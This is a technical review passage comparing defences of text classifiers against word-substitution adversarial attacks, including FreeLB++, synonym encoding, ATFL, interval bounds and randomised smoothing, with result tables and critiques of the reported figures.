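A classifier trained with FreeLB++ is still far from secure. The attacks succeeded on 41% to 56% of the news items and 51% to 57% of the reviews. They did need more queries on reviews, where TextFooler averaged 1,026 against FreeLB++ and 488 against the base model.

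### From FreeLB to FreeLB++

FreeLB++ drops the projection that keeps the perturbations of PGD and FreeLB within ε, and takes more steps of length α:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert}, \qquad g(\delta_t) = \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big) .$$

The perturbation still cannot grow without limit. Dividing the gradient by its own length gives a vector of length 1, so each step adds a vector of length α. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

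$$\lVert \delta_{t+1} \rVert \le \lVert \delta_t \rVert + \alpha .$$

Applying this to each step gives $\lVert \delta_t \rVert \le \lVert \delta_0 \rVert + t\alpha$. Li, Xu and colleagues write the bound as $t\alpha$, which leaves out the small initial random shift $\delta_0$. The number of steps now limits the size of the perturbation, as ε did before. With α = 0.1, three steps can move a text by 0.3 and thirty steps by 3.

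The perturbation reaches the full length $t\alpha$ only if every step points in the same direction. In practice, the steps are fairly close to aligned. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) compared the perturbations from one step and from many steps on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The two had the same sign in more than 90% of their entries, compared with about half for unrelated directions.

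In the two-word example, the classifier gives "terrible acting" a gap of 1.5 between the logits, and each 0.1 of movement in the worst direction lowers the gap by 0.3. Three steps of 0.1 reduce the gap to 0.6, while five reduce it to zero. Five steps also move the text by 0.5, the same distance as the swap from "terrible" to "horrific", so training with five steps covers that swap and training with three does not.

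Li, Xu and colleagues don't give their α, but an assumed value of 0.1 can illustrate the scale. Thirty steps could then cover a total distance of 3. Yang, Wang and He measured an average distance of 1.48 between two words in BERT, so thirty steps could cover four swaps of that length (1.48 × √4 = 2.96). An attacker may change 13 words in a news item of average length. Thirty steps would cover all 13 only if each replacement lay within 0.83 of the original word, which may well be true of close synonyms.

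### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Li, Xu and colleagues varied the number of steps and attacked the resulting networks. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, both for FreeLB++ and for PGD without the norm bound. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Both measures fell after their peaks.

A researcher who tunes this training for ordinary texts would therefore choose much smaller perturbations than the ones that defend best. Miyato et al. and Zhu et al. were interested in ordinary texts, which helps explain why their perturbations were small.

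Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to wider exploration of the embedding space. With few steps, training never reaches the region where a strong attack lands. They attribute the fall to shifted texts that no longer resemble the originals, so the network learns from inputs unlike any it will receive in use. In the two-word example, ten steps would lower the gap to −1.5. The shifted vectors might then lie close to the words of a favourable review, while the training label would still be "negative".

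In an extreme case, *SemRoDe* ran FreeLB++ for about 30 steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and replaced each shifted vector with the nearest token. A sentence about Woods losing out on the majors became "strong lost partners love the majors". With the reported step size of 5, the perturbation could reach a length of 150, about a hundred times the average distance between two words in BERT. *SemRoDe* also found that training became less effective when so many steps changed the tokens often.

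The two peaks probably differ because PGD trains only on the last and longest perturbation, while FreeLB++ also trains on the shorter ones from earlier steps. Very long perturbations should therefore start to harm PGD sooner.

### How much of the gain comes from the larger perturbation?

Li, Xu and colleagues also kept the norm bound and varied its size. The results are percentages on AG news:

| Method | ε | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
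|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 or no bound | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 or no bound | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

This is the best evidence that size matters, because only ε changes between the rows for a method. For PGD, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler. (The last PGD figure under TextFooler may be slightly too high: Li, Xu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 55.3% for it, which would imply an accuracy of about 42.6%.)

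They conclude that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise with ε. Accuracy under TextFooler does, but FreeLB's clean accuracy was highest at ε = 0.1, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest at the smallest bound. PGD achieved nearly all of its gain against BERT-Attack by ε = 0.1. On AG News, larger perturbations therefore seem to stop helping against BERT-Attack once accuracy reaches about 45%.

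The table also conflicts with the main results. FreeLB without a bound scores 45.8% under TextFooler in the table, while FreeLB++, which is supposed to be the same method, scores 51.5% in the main comparison. The most likely reason is that the two experiments used different numbers of steps. Li, Xu and colleagues report a "step size" of 30 on AG news and 10 on IMDB for the main comparison, but these figures are almost certainly step counts. A single step of length 30 would be about twenty times the average distance between two words, and accuracy also peaked at 30 when they varied the number of steps.

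They give no step count for the experiment on ε. The results for ε = 1 are identical to those without a bound, so the perturbations never grew longer than 1. Thirty steps in roughly the same direction would stay within that length only if α were about 0.03 or less. A different random seed could also account for part of the 5.7 points.

A more serious doubt is that the main comparison may have tested ordinary FreeLB with much smaller perturbations than its developers intended. FreeLB's 31.6% under TextFooler is close to the 30.5% for ε = 0.01, which suggests a similar bound. Li, Xu and colleagues call 0.01 typical, citing Zhu and colleagues. However, Abouzaid and colleagues used bounds between 0.15 and 0.6, with three steps of 0.025 to 0.15, and say they followed the settings in the original FreeLB paper.

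*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds to this doubt. It reports that plain FreeLB kept 49.9% accuracy under TextFooler on AG news, nearly as much as FreeLB++ kept in the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues. Differences in the attacks could explain part of the disagreement, but the 20-point advantage of FreeLB++ over FreeLB on AG news is still uncertain. The 16-point advantage on IMDB is better supported, because the paper reports 28.9% accuracy for FreeLB there, close to the 29.4% in the earlier comparison.

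### Tests under the same limits

A second team repeated the comparison with the base model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, used the same three attacks and the same kinds of limits, and averaged their results over five random seeds. They added RoBERTa and a third task, QNLI, in which the network decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attacker could change 20% of the words there. Each cell gives the percentage for the base model and then for FreeLB++:

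| Network and dataset | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG news | 94.4 → 95.0 | 10.2 → 54.7 | 25.4 → 56.5 | 27.1 → 44.6 |
| BERT, IMDB | 93.3 → 94.3 | 7.7 → 44.2 | 8.3 → 39.6 | 10.5 → 40.6 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.8 → 90.3 | 21.5 → 45.6 | 15.5 → 40.2 | 13.3 → 30.5 |
| RoBERTa, AG news | 94.9 → 95.4 | 34.1 → 57.5 | 36.9 → 62.9 | 43.6 → 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.6 → 95.3 | 21.3 → 46.0 | 17.9 → 42.1 | 13.6 → 33.9 |
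| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.8 → 92.8 | 26.6 → 33.9 | 22.5 → 27.7 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

On AG news and IMDB, the FreeLB++ scores for BERT are all within about three points of the earlier ones, so the advantage over the base model did not come from a lucky seed. The advantage also holds for RoBERTa on both datasets. On AG news, BERT-Attack is again the most damaging of the three attacks on the defended BERT, reducing its score to 44.6%.

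On QNLI, the benefit of FreeLB++ depends on the network. BERT's accuracy under attack rose by between 17 and 25 points, while RoBERTa's rose by at most 7.3 and did not rise at all under BERT-Attack. RoBERTa was the more robust of the two without any defence, but with FreeLB++ it had the lower accuracy under attack.

The IMDB averages also overstate robustness on long reviews. Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted the reviews by length and found that TextFooler succeeded on nearly all those longer than 300 tokens, even against FreeLB++. The defended network's 44.2% therefore comes almost entirely from shorter reviews. A 10% limit allows 30 changes in a 300-token review but only 10 in a 100-token one, and the query limit also grows with length.

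Attackers who know the network's parameters do much more damage. T-PGD, an adaptation of projected gradient descent that produces real texts, cut the FreeLB++ network's accuracy to 19.6% on AG news and 15.5% on IMDB. The base model's accuracy fell to 8.8% and 3.0%. InfoBERT did better than FreeLB++, with 32.1% and 25.4%. Under SemAttack, another such attack, FreeLB++ scored 58.2% on AG news but only 3.4% on IMDB. The high scores therefore hold for attackers who see only the classifier's output.

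### Short film reviews

The advantage of FreeLB++ nearly disappears in the experiments on short film reviews in *SemRoDe*. The table again gives the base model's percentage and then that of FreeLB++:

| Network | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 → 84.2 | 21.2 → 26.6 | 13.8 → 16.4 | 32.6 → 32.4 | 5.8 → 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | 89.6 → 91.6 | 24.0 → 29.4 | 12.0 → 20.0 | 33.2 → 33.8 | 5.0 → 6.6 |

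The largest gain is 8 points, whereas BERT gained 32 points under TextFooler on AG News in the first study. TextFooler still fooled the defended BERT on 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

Looser limits on the attacker are one possible reason, but the similarity thresholds aren't enough to confirm it. *SemRoDe* uses a threshold of 0.5 for angular similarity, which can't be compared directly with a cosine threshold of 0.84 because angular similarity has more than one definition. Under one, a score of 0.5 allows an angle of 90 degrees between the two texts' vectors, which is hardly a limit at all. Under another, it allows 0.5 radians, or a cosine of 0.88, which is stricter than 0.84.

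The reviews themselves may matter more. In an excerpt of about 20 words, one or two words often determine the sentiment, so replacing them can be enough to change the classifier's prediction. Perturbations large enough to cover those swaps might also reach words of the opposite sentiment. The best number of steps probably also differs by dataset, as it did between AG news and IMDB, so a setting chosen for news could work poorly on film reviews.

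Data augmentation did no better on these reviews. Adding texts generated by TextFooler to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack from 13.8% to 11.8%. The failure is therefore not limited to embedding perturbation, though the method *SemRoDe* proposes reached 39.0%.

### Cost, and attempts to reduce it

The additional steps make training slow. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that FreeLB++ took 10.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the training times in *SemRoDe* give a ratio of 12.7. The trained classifier is no slower than the base model, because training changes only its weights.

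Yang, Liu and He argue that most of this computation is unnecessary, based on two observations on IMDB. Single-step and multi-step perturbations are similar, as mentioned above, and the perturbations for the same text in successive epochs agree in sign in 77% to 97% of their entries.

Their method, Fast Adversarial Training, therefore takes a single long step. It first adds a small random shift with the same signs as the text's perturbation from the previous epoch. Training with $T$ steps of PGD needs $T+1$ backward passes per text in each epoch, so ten steps need eleven passes. The single-step method needs only two, and the time saved can go into more epochs. A variant computes new perturbations only every few epochs and reuses the old ones in between.

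They report that their method made BERT more robust than the other defences they tested on AG news, IMDB and QNLI. If one step works as well as many, then the length of the perturbation protects the network, and the many steps of FreeLB++ are mainly a slow way of reaching that length. But the comparison doesn't isolate length, because their method also changes the starting point and allows longer training.

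*SemRoDe* includes another fast-training successor, DSRM, which perturbs the embeddings only when the loss falls below a threshold. Training with DSRM took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training. Under TextFooler, it kept 20.0% accuracy with BERT and 25.2% with RoBERTa, compared with 16.4% and 20.0% for FreeLB++. These are small improvements on a dataset where neither method does well.

### Newer defences and a larger model

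FreeLB++ no longer has the highest scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested RSMI, a defence from 2023 that combines random noise with masked words. Under TextFooler, BERT classified 60.0% of IMDB reviews correctly with RSMI, compared with 44.2% with FreeLB++. RSMI lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points relative to the base model.

Their own method, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the network's last internal representation of a text, removes it with a small trained layer, and averages ten versions. It reached 84.5% under TextFooler on AG news when added to FreeLB++ and 80.3% when added to an ordinary BERT, so FreeLB++ contributed only about four points. The comparison makes the newer methods look somewhat better than they are. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that random noise makes the classifier's scores uncertain, so an attacker has more trouble finding the words worth changing. FreeLB++ lacks this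 protection because it gives the same scores each time.

In the most recent test of these methods, Abouzaid and colleagues trained Llama 3, a much larger network, using FreeLB with its norm bound and three steps. They attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and misspellings. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.5% to 67.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking task, and from 40.6% to 65.0% on SIQA. It fell from 51.0% to 43.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and from 48.0% to 22.1% on CommonsenseQA. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that protection against shifted embeddings does not consistently carry over to changed words.

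Some of these figures are doubtful. The base model does better on HotpotQA under attack than on the unaltered questions, where it scores 44.0%. Accuracy and the share of wrong answers under attack should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110% for the network with FreeLB on FEVER and 111% for the base model on CommonsenseQA. The size of the drop on CommonsenseQA is therefore uncertain. If the base model's share of wrong answers (63.1%) is correct, its accuracy under attack was about 37% instead of 48%, which is still well above the 22.1% with FreeLB. On the unaltered questions, the network with FreeLB did better than the base model, with 74.1% against 68.1%.

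The experiment didn't include FreeLB++ and used the bounds that Zhu and colleagues had chosen for BERT and RoBERTa, so it doesn't show whether larger perturbations would have helped. Distances between word embeddings differ from one network to another, so the same ε may be a substantial shift in BERT and a negligible or excessive one in Llama 3.

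## The case for building the defence from synonyms

In embedding-perturbation training, the defender has to guess how far to shift each word's embedding. An attacker who swaps words can only replace them with other words, and a defender can list many of these replacements in advance. Some researchers therefore argue that a defence should start from a list of synonyms and make the classifier give the same answer for a word and all its synonyms, however far apart their embeddings are.

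Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, write that adversarial training on perturbed embeddings and defensive distillation cannot resist word-level attacks, citing the synonym-encoding study by Wang, Jin and colleagues. That study tested only data augmentation, not either of these methods. The case for synonym-based defences therefore rests on their own performance.

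### Giving synonyms a shared code

In their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), Wang, Jin and colleagues place an encoder in front of the network to replace each word with one representative of its group of synonyms. Two texts that differ only by swaps within a group become the same input, so the classifier has to give them the same answer.

The encoder goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. For each word without a code, it looks up the word's synonyms, defined as at most ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. If any synonym has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The encoder then assigns the same code to every synonym that still lacks one.

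Suppose the vocabulary is "film", "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrific", in order of frequency. "Bad" is 0.4 from "awful", "awful" is 0.3 from "terrible", and "terrible" is 0.4 from "horrific". All other pairs are more than 0.5 apart.

1. "Film" has no synonyms and becomes its own code.
2. "Bad" becomes its own code and passes it to "awful".
3. "Terrible" has the synonyms "awful" and "horrific". "Awful" already has the code "bad", so "terrible" takes that code and passes it to "horrific".
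4. "Awful" and "horrific" already have codes, so the encoder skips them.

The network now treats "terrible film", "awful film" and "horrific film" as "bad film", so swapping these words has no effect. It also no longer distinguishes "bad" from "horrific", although the two are too far apart to count as synonyms.

The result depends on the order in which words are encoded. If "horrific" were more frequent than "terrible", it would come up before "terrible" had a code, and the two would form a separate group. "Awful" would have the code "bad" and "terrible" the code "horrific", so a swap between the two closest words in the vocabulary would still change the input. Such gaps probably explain why encoded networks lose some accuracy under attack even when the attacker uses the same vectors. Wang, Jin and colleagues found that a random order gave much weaker protection than sorting by frequency.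 Sorting only the 5,000 most frequent words was enough for the older networks, and 400 were enough for BERT.

PWWS reduced accuracy on IMDB to 4.4% for the convolutional base model, but only to 71.1% for the encoded network. For BERT, the figures were 40.7% without encoding and 89.3% with it. The encoded BERT's clean accuracy was 89.5%, so the attack had almost no effect on it. Across three datasets and four types of network, encoding lowered clean accuracy by between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

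Merging synonyms may erase distinctions a classifier needs. In response to this objection, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG news items with arbitrary words, which lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 2.4 points. This shows that a topic classifier tolerates scattered noise, but it is weaker evidence for a task such as predicting star ratings, where the difference between "good" and "superb" matters. Widening the synonym groups raised accuracy under attack until the maximum distance reached 0.5. Beyond that, accuracy fell because the groups began to include words with other meanings.

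### Training on fresh swaps

A defender can also leave the vocabulary intact and train the network on real swaps, chosen anew as the network changes. This needs a fast attack. The fast gradient projection method of Wang, Yang and colleagues estimates the effect of replacing word $w$ with synonym $\hat w$ from the gradient of the loss:

$$(\hat w - w) \cdot \nabla_w L .$$

In the earlier example "terrible acting", the embedding of "terrible" is (0.5, −0.2), and the gradient of the loss for that word is about (−0.365, 0.365). "Horrific" lies at (0.2, 0.2), so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.3 × 0.365 + 0.4 × 0.365 = 0.26. If "awful" lies at (0.6, 0.3), the estimated rise is 0.15, so the attack picks "horrific". The loss actually rises by 0.44 for "horrific" and 0.20 for "awful", so the estimates are too low but rank the two words correctly.

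The attack makes the swap with the highest estimate in the whole text, then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifier's prediction changes. It replaces less than 25% of the words. Each round needs one backward pass instead of a query for every candidate. Attacking 200 AG News items on an LSTM took 29 seconds, compared with 643 for a greedy search and 28,203 for PWWS.

Ren and colleagues had found that the gradient was a poor guide for choosing synonyms on a news classifier. The fast method still cut a convolutional network's accuracy on AG News to 37.5%, the same as PWWS did. It uses only close synonyms and recomputes the gradient after every swap, which probably makes its estimates more reliable.

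The defence built on this attack is called ATFL. For each text $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the training loss is

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x') + \tfrac12 \lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert ,$$

where $F$ gives the logits. The last term penalises any difference between the logits for the two versions. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained networks without it, which shows how much the fresh swaps achieve alone. These are the percentage accuracies under PWWS on 200 AG news items:

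| Network | Base model | Fresh swaps | Fresh swaps and logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | 30.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 29.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the synonym swaps. Augmentation with stored texts brought the same convolutional network to only 52.0% under the same attack, so a large and current supply of altered texts adds about 25 points there. ATFL lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points on the three datasets tested. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training for images, left the convolutional network at 33.5%, below the base model.

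Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, adapted the idea to BERT and RoBERTa. Running an attack between all training steps is impractical for networks of that size, so they generate new adversarial texts once per epoch, equal in number to 20% of the training set. Their attack, A2T, ranks words by gradient size and replaces them with neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. It checks whether the meaning is preserved with a small network that needs a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

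They then attacked the trained networks with methods not used in training. Each cell shows the attack success rate against BERT before and after training, so lower is better. The PSO attack takes its replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
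| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

The gains are clear on IMDB and almost absent on short reviews, except against PSO. They are also much smaller than those of ATFL, but the two studies used different networks, attacks and datasets. But Yoo and Qi's method barely reduces clean accuracy. BERT gained 0.2 to 0.5 points on all three kinds of review and lost 0.1 on a textual entailment task.

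The source of the synonyms affected this result. When Yoo and Qi used a language model to generate the replacements, clean accuracy fell in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3 points. They suspect that many of these replacements changed the meaning of the text, so the network was trained on examples with wrong labels.

### Covering the region between synonyms

Training on individual swaps leaves most combinations untried. Two defences, DNE (2020) and ASCC (2021), train on a continuous region instead, which allows them to search with gradients. The region is the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, that is, every weighted average

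$$\sum_j \lambda_j v_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \lambda_j = 1 .$$

For "terrible", "horrific" and "awful", the convex hull is a triangle with the three words at its corners. ASCC searches each word's hull for the point that raises the loss most and trains the network on that point.

Like embedding perturbation, this produces vectors that match no word, but the synonyms determine how far each word may move and in which direction. The triangle includes "horrific", which lies outside a norm bound of 0.3, but excludes points equally far away on the other side of "terrible", where a word with a different meaning might lie.

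DNE also classifies several randomly altered versions of each text and combines the results. Neither method proves that an attack will fail, because the search for the worst point can miss it.

### Carrying a box through the network

Interval bound propagation gives such a proof. Separate teams led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang applied it to word substitution in 2019. The method replaces a word's embedding with a box that contains the word and all its listed synonyms, then calculates the range of outputs the box can produce.

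In the running example, the three words lie at (0.5, −0.2), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3). In the smallest box around them, the first entry ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from −0.2 to 0.3. Suppose "acting" has no synonyms and stays at (0.1, 0.6). The classifier's single layer computes the gap between the logits for "negative" and "positive" with the weights (2, −2, 1, 0).

To find the lowest possible gap, take the lower end of each range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative:

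$$2(0.2) - 2(0.3) + 1(0.1) + 0(0.6) = -0.1 .$$

The opposite choice gives the highest gap, 2(0.6) − 2(−0.2) + 0.1 = 1.7. The lowest gap is −0.1, so the classifier is not certified for this text. Certification requires the lowest gap to be above zero, which would mean that no listed swap could change the answer.

Yet no listed word defeats the classifier. The gap is 1.5 with "terrible", 0.7 with "awful" and 0.1 with "horrific". The gap of −0.1 occurs at the corner (0.2, 0.3), which combines the first entry of "horrific" with the second entry of "awful" and matches neither word. Within the triangle formed by the three words, the gap is at least 0.1. The box is easier to calculate with than the triangle, but it contains more points that no attacker can reach.

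In a deeper network, the range of each unit's output becomes the input to the next layer, and the error grows. Suppose two units both copy the first entry, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a calculation that uses only their separate ranges gives −0.4 to 0.4. After several layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

Training therefore includes the worst case the boxes allow. In the example, the worst-case loss is 0.74, compared with 0.20 for the original text. Reducing this loss makes the network less sensitive throughout the box, including the corners that match no word, which lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. In Wang, Jin and colleagues' experiment, the convolutional network reached 72.5% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, but its clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 78.6%.

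SEM reached 71.1% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 86.8%. The attacks used only 200 texts, so the 1.4-point difference under attack is too small to be meaningful, but the 8.2-point difference on the full set of clean reviews is real. In return, interval bounds offer the possibility of a proof for an individual text.

They also work poorly on some networks. On Yahoo questions, an LSTM trained with them was 51.2% accurate on clean text, down from 71.6%, and only 30.0% accurate under PWWS. Wang, Jin and colleagues left BERT out of this part of the comparison because the available techniques couldn't give tight enough bounds for such a large network.

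### Bounding the slope and the curvature

*S-GBT*, a paper of June 2026, limits how quickly the output can change instead of calculating its range directly. It builds on growth bound matrices (GBM), which two of its three authors published in 2025. A growth bound $M_j$ is a number that the slope of the output with respect to input $j$ never exceeds. *S-GBT* adds similar limits $T_{jk}$ on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. For a shift δ,

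$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

If a swap moves one entry by 0.4 and the limits are 3 and 0.5, the output changes by at most 1.2 + 0.04 = 1.24, which would not be enough to close a gap of 1.5 between the logits. Training penalises large values of $M$ and $T$ so that more texts meet the condition.

The second term loosens the guarantee, although the paper claims that it makes it tighter. $M_j$ limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum alone already limits the change, to 1.2 in the example, and adding another positive number can only raise that limit. Penalising curvature may still lead to a better network, but experiments would have to show this.

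These are the percentage accuracies that *S-GBT* reports on IMDB:

| Defence | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, PWWS | Bidirectional LSTM, clean | Bidirectional LSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.7 | 0.6 | 89.1 | 0.2 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 67.5 |
| SEM | 87.6 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 61.9 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 84.3 | 74.2 |
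| GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 76.8 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 | 88.4 | 86.1 |

The figures under attack count only texts that the network had classified correctly beforehand, which is why the convolutional network with S-GBT appears to do better under attack than on ordinary texts. As a share of all texts, its accuracy under PWWS would be 79.4% × 80.3%, or about 64%. By the same calculation, the bidirectional LSTM's would be about 76%.

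The other rows may use a different count. The convolutional base model and ATFL have exactly the scores that Yang and colleagues published in 2022, which suggests that *S-GBT* took some rows from earlier work. If those rows count all texts, the convolutional network with S-GBT is well below interval bounds and ASCC. It is also below GBM, whether GBM's 76% is a share of all texts or only of the correctly classified ones, which would make it 69% of all texts.

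*S-GBT* reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions, but that figure comes from running the PSO attack on a convolutional network. A failed attack doesn't prove that every other combination of swaps would fail, and the paper doesn't report how many texts its bound certifies. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for the base model, so it still classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack.

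The method also depends on the type of network. In convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation and max-pooling, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so there is nothing to penalise. The experiments used a smooth activation and didn't include BERT or any other transformer.

### Random substitution and masking

Wang and Wang protect a classifier by replacing random words with random synonyms, both during training and each time it classifies a text. Their defence works with any network. They argue that SEM's fixed codes can make an altered text very different from anything in the training data, whereas random replacement lets the network learn from many versions of each text.

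On IMDB, their method raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, and a convolutional network's from 13.5% to 81.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the LSTM and rose by 0.2 for the convolutional network. As with DiffuseDef, part of the gain may come from random changes in the scores that confuse the attacker.

SAFER (2020) and RanMASK (2021) use randomised smoothing, which classifies many random versions of a text and combines the results. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, while RanMASK hides random words. If the results are combined by vote, a counting argument can guarantee robustness against word substitution within set limits.

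Take a news item of 44 words, and suppose each version hides 40 of them and leaves four visible. An attacker has changed three words. A version in which all three are hidden is the same for the original text and the altered one, so its vote can't change. The share of such versions is

$$\binom{41}{4} \Big/ \binom{44}{4} \approx 0.75 .$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most about 25% of the votes. If more than 75% of the votes on the original text are for the correct class, that class keeps its majority whatever the three new words are. The guarantee is statistical because the system estimates the share of votes from a sample.

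The protection shrinks quickly as the attacker changes more words. With seven changed words, the attacker can influence more than half of the versions, so by this count even a unanimous vote provides no guarantee. Li, Xu and colleagues allowed attackers to change 13 words in an item of this length.

SAFER's guarantee depends on how much the synonym sets overlap. If "terrible" and "horrific" can each turn into any of five words, and four of those words are the same, 80% of the random versions of the text can still coincide after one swap. After three such swaps, the share falls to 0.8³, or 51%, and the guarantee holds only if the vote is nearly unanimous. If the attacker uses a word from outside the list, the two sets may have nothing in common, and the guarantee is lost.

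Li, Xu and colleagues found that voting also makes these defences look more robust than they are. Under TextFooler on AG news, SAFER's accuracy was 78.6% when the versions voted, but 31.8% when the system averaged their logits. A variant of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words scored 68.6% with voting and 21.5% without it, barely above the base model's 19.1%. Hiding two words out of 44 can't guarantee robustness to three swaps, so almost all of that variant's apparent robustness came from the voting.

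Small changes to a text often leave every vote unchanged. The score then doesn't change either, so TextFooler skips the word. A saturated softmax hides progress from an attacker in much the same way. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logits when testing a defence. But the counting argument holds for votes and not for averaged logits, which have no upper limit, so these tests attack a slightly different classifier from the one that has the guarantee.

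Either way, the defence requires extra computation each time the classifier is used. Li, Xu and colleagues classified 100 versions of every news item and 16 of every film review.

### Whose list of synonyms?

In the experiments of Wang, Jin and colleagues, the attacker and the defender took their synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues did the same. This setup is the most favourable case for a synonym-based defence, because the defender has prepared for every swap the attacker can make.

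Li, Xu and colleagues gave the two sides different lists. The attackers used counter-fitted vectors, except in BERT-Attack, which generates its own candidates. The defenders used ordinary GloVe vectors, and RanMASK needed no list. These are the percentage accuracies for BERT, with logits averaged for the defences that use several versions of a text:

| Defence | AG news, clean | AG news, TextFooler | AG news, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
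|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

All four still improve on the base model under both attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues describe RanMASK as the best of the certified defences when the defender doesn't know the attacker's list. This is true on AG News, but SAFER did better on IMDB, by 17.5 points under TextFooler.

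They then repeated the AG news test and gave the defenders the attacker's list. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy with the defender's own list, followed by the accuracy with the attacker's:

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 → 93.8 | 31.8 → 46.6 | 41.2 → 55.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 → 93.4 | 28.7 → 44.9 | 28.2 → 42.2 |
| ASCC | 92.3 → 91.4 | 28.2 → 39.0 | 37.0 → 44.2 |

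The gain over the base model under TextFooler roughly doubles when the defence uses the attacker's list. Sharing the list added 7 to 16 points in these tests, a difference too large to be due to chance with 1,000 texts. But none of the three matched the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached under TextFooler without a list.

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume the defender has no access to the attacker's synonym list, because nobody can restrict which synonyms an attacker uses. *S-GBT* also says that assuming a shared list is often unrealistic. BERT-Attack supports their point, since it has no fixed list to share.

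There is a reasonable case for building a defence from a list of synonyms. A guarantee has to name the set of changes it covers, so a proof about "all synonyms" needs a definition of a synonym. Attackers also tend to use public sources, such as counter-fitted vectors and WordNet, which defenders can use too. Sharing a list also makes defences easier to compare, because differences in their results can't come from differences in their lists.

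Li, Xu and colleagues' test probably exaggerates how much defenders lose by not knowing the attacker's list. Ordinary GloVe vectors place antonyms close together, so defenders who used them trained their networks to ignore some differences in meaning that matter. Part of the gain from sharing the list may therefore come from its being a better list, regardless of whether the attacker uses it. A fairer test would give the defender a good list from a different source, such as WordNet.

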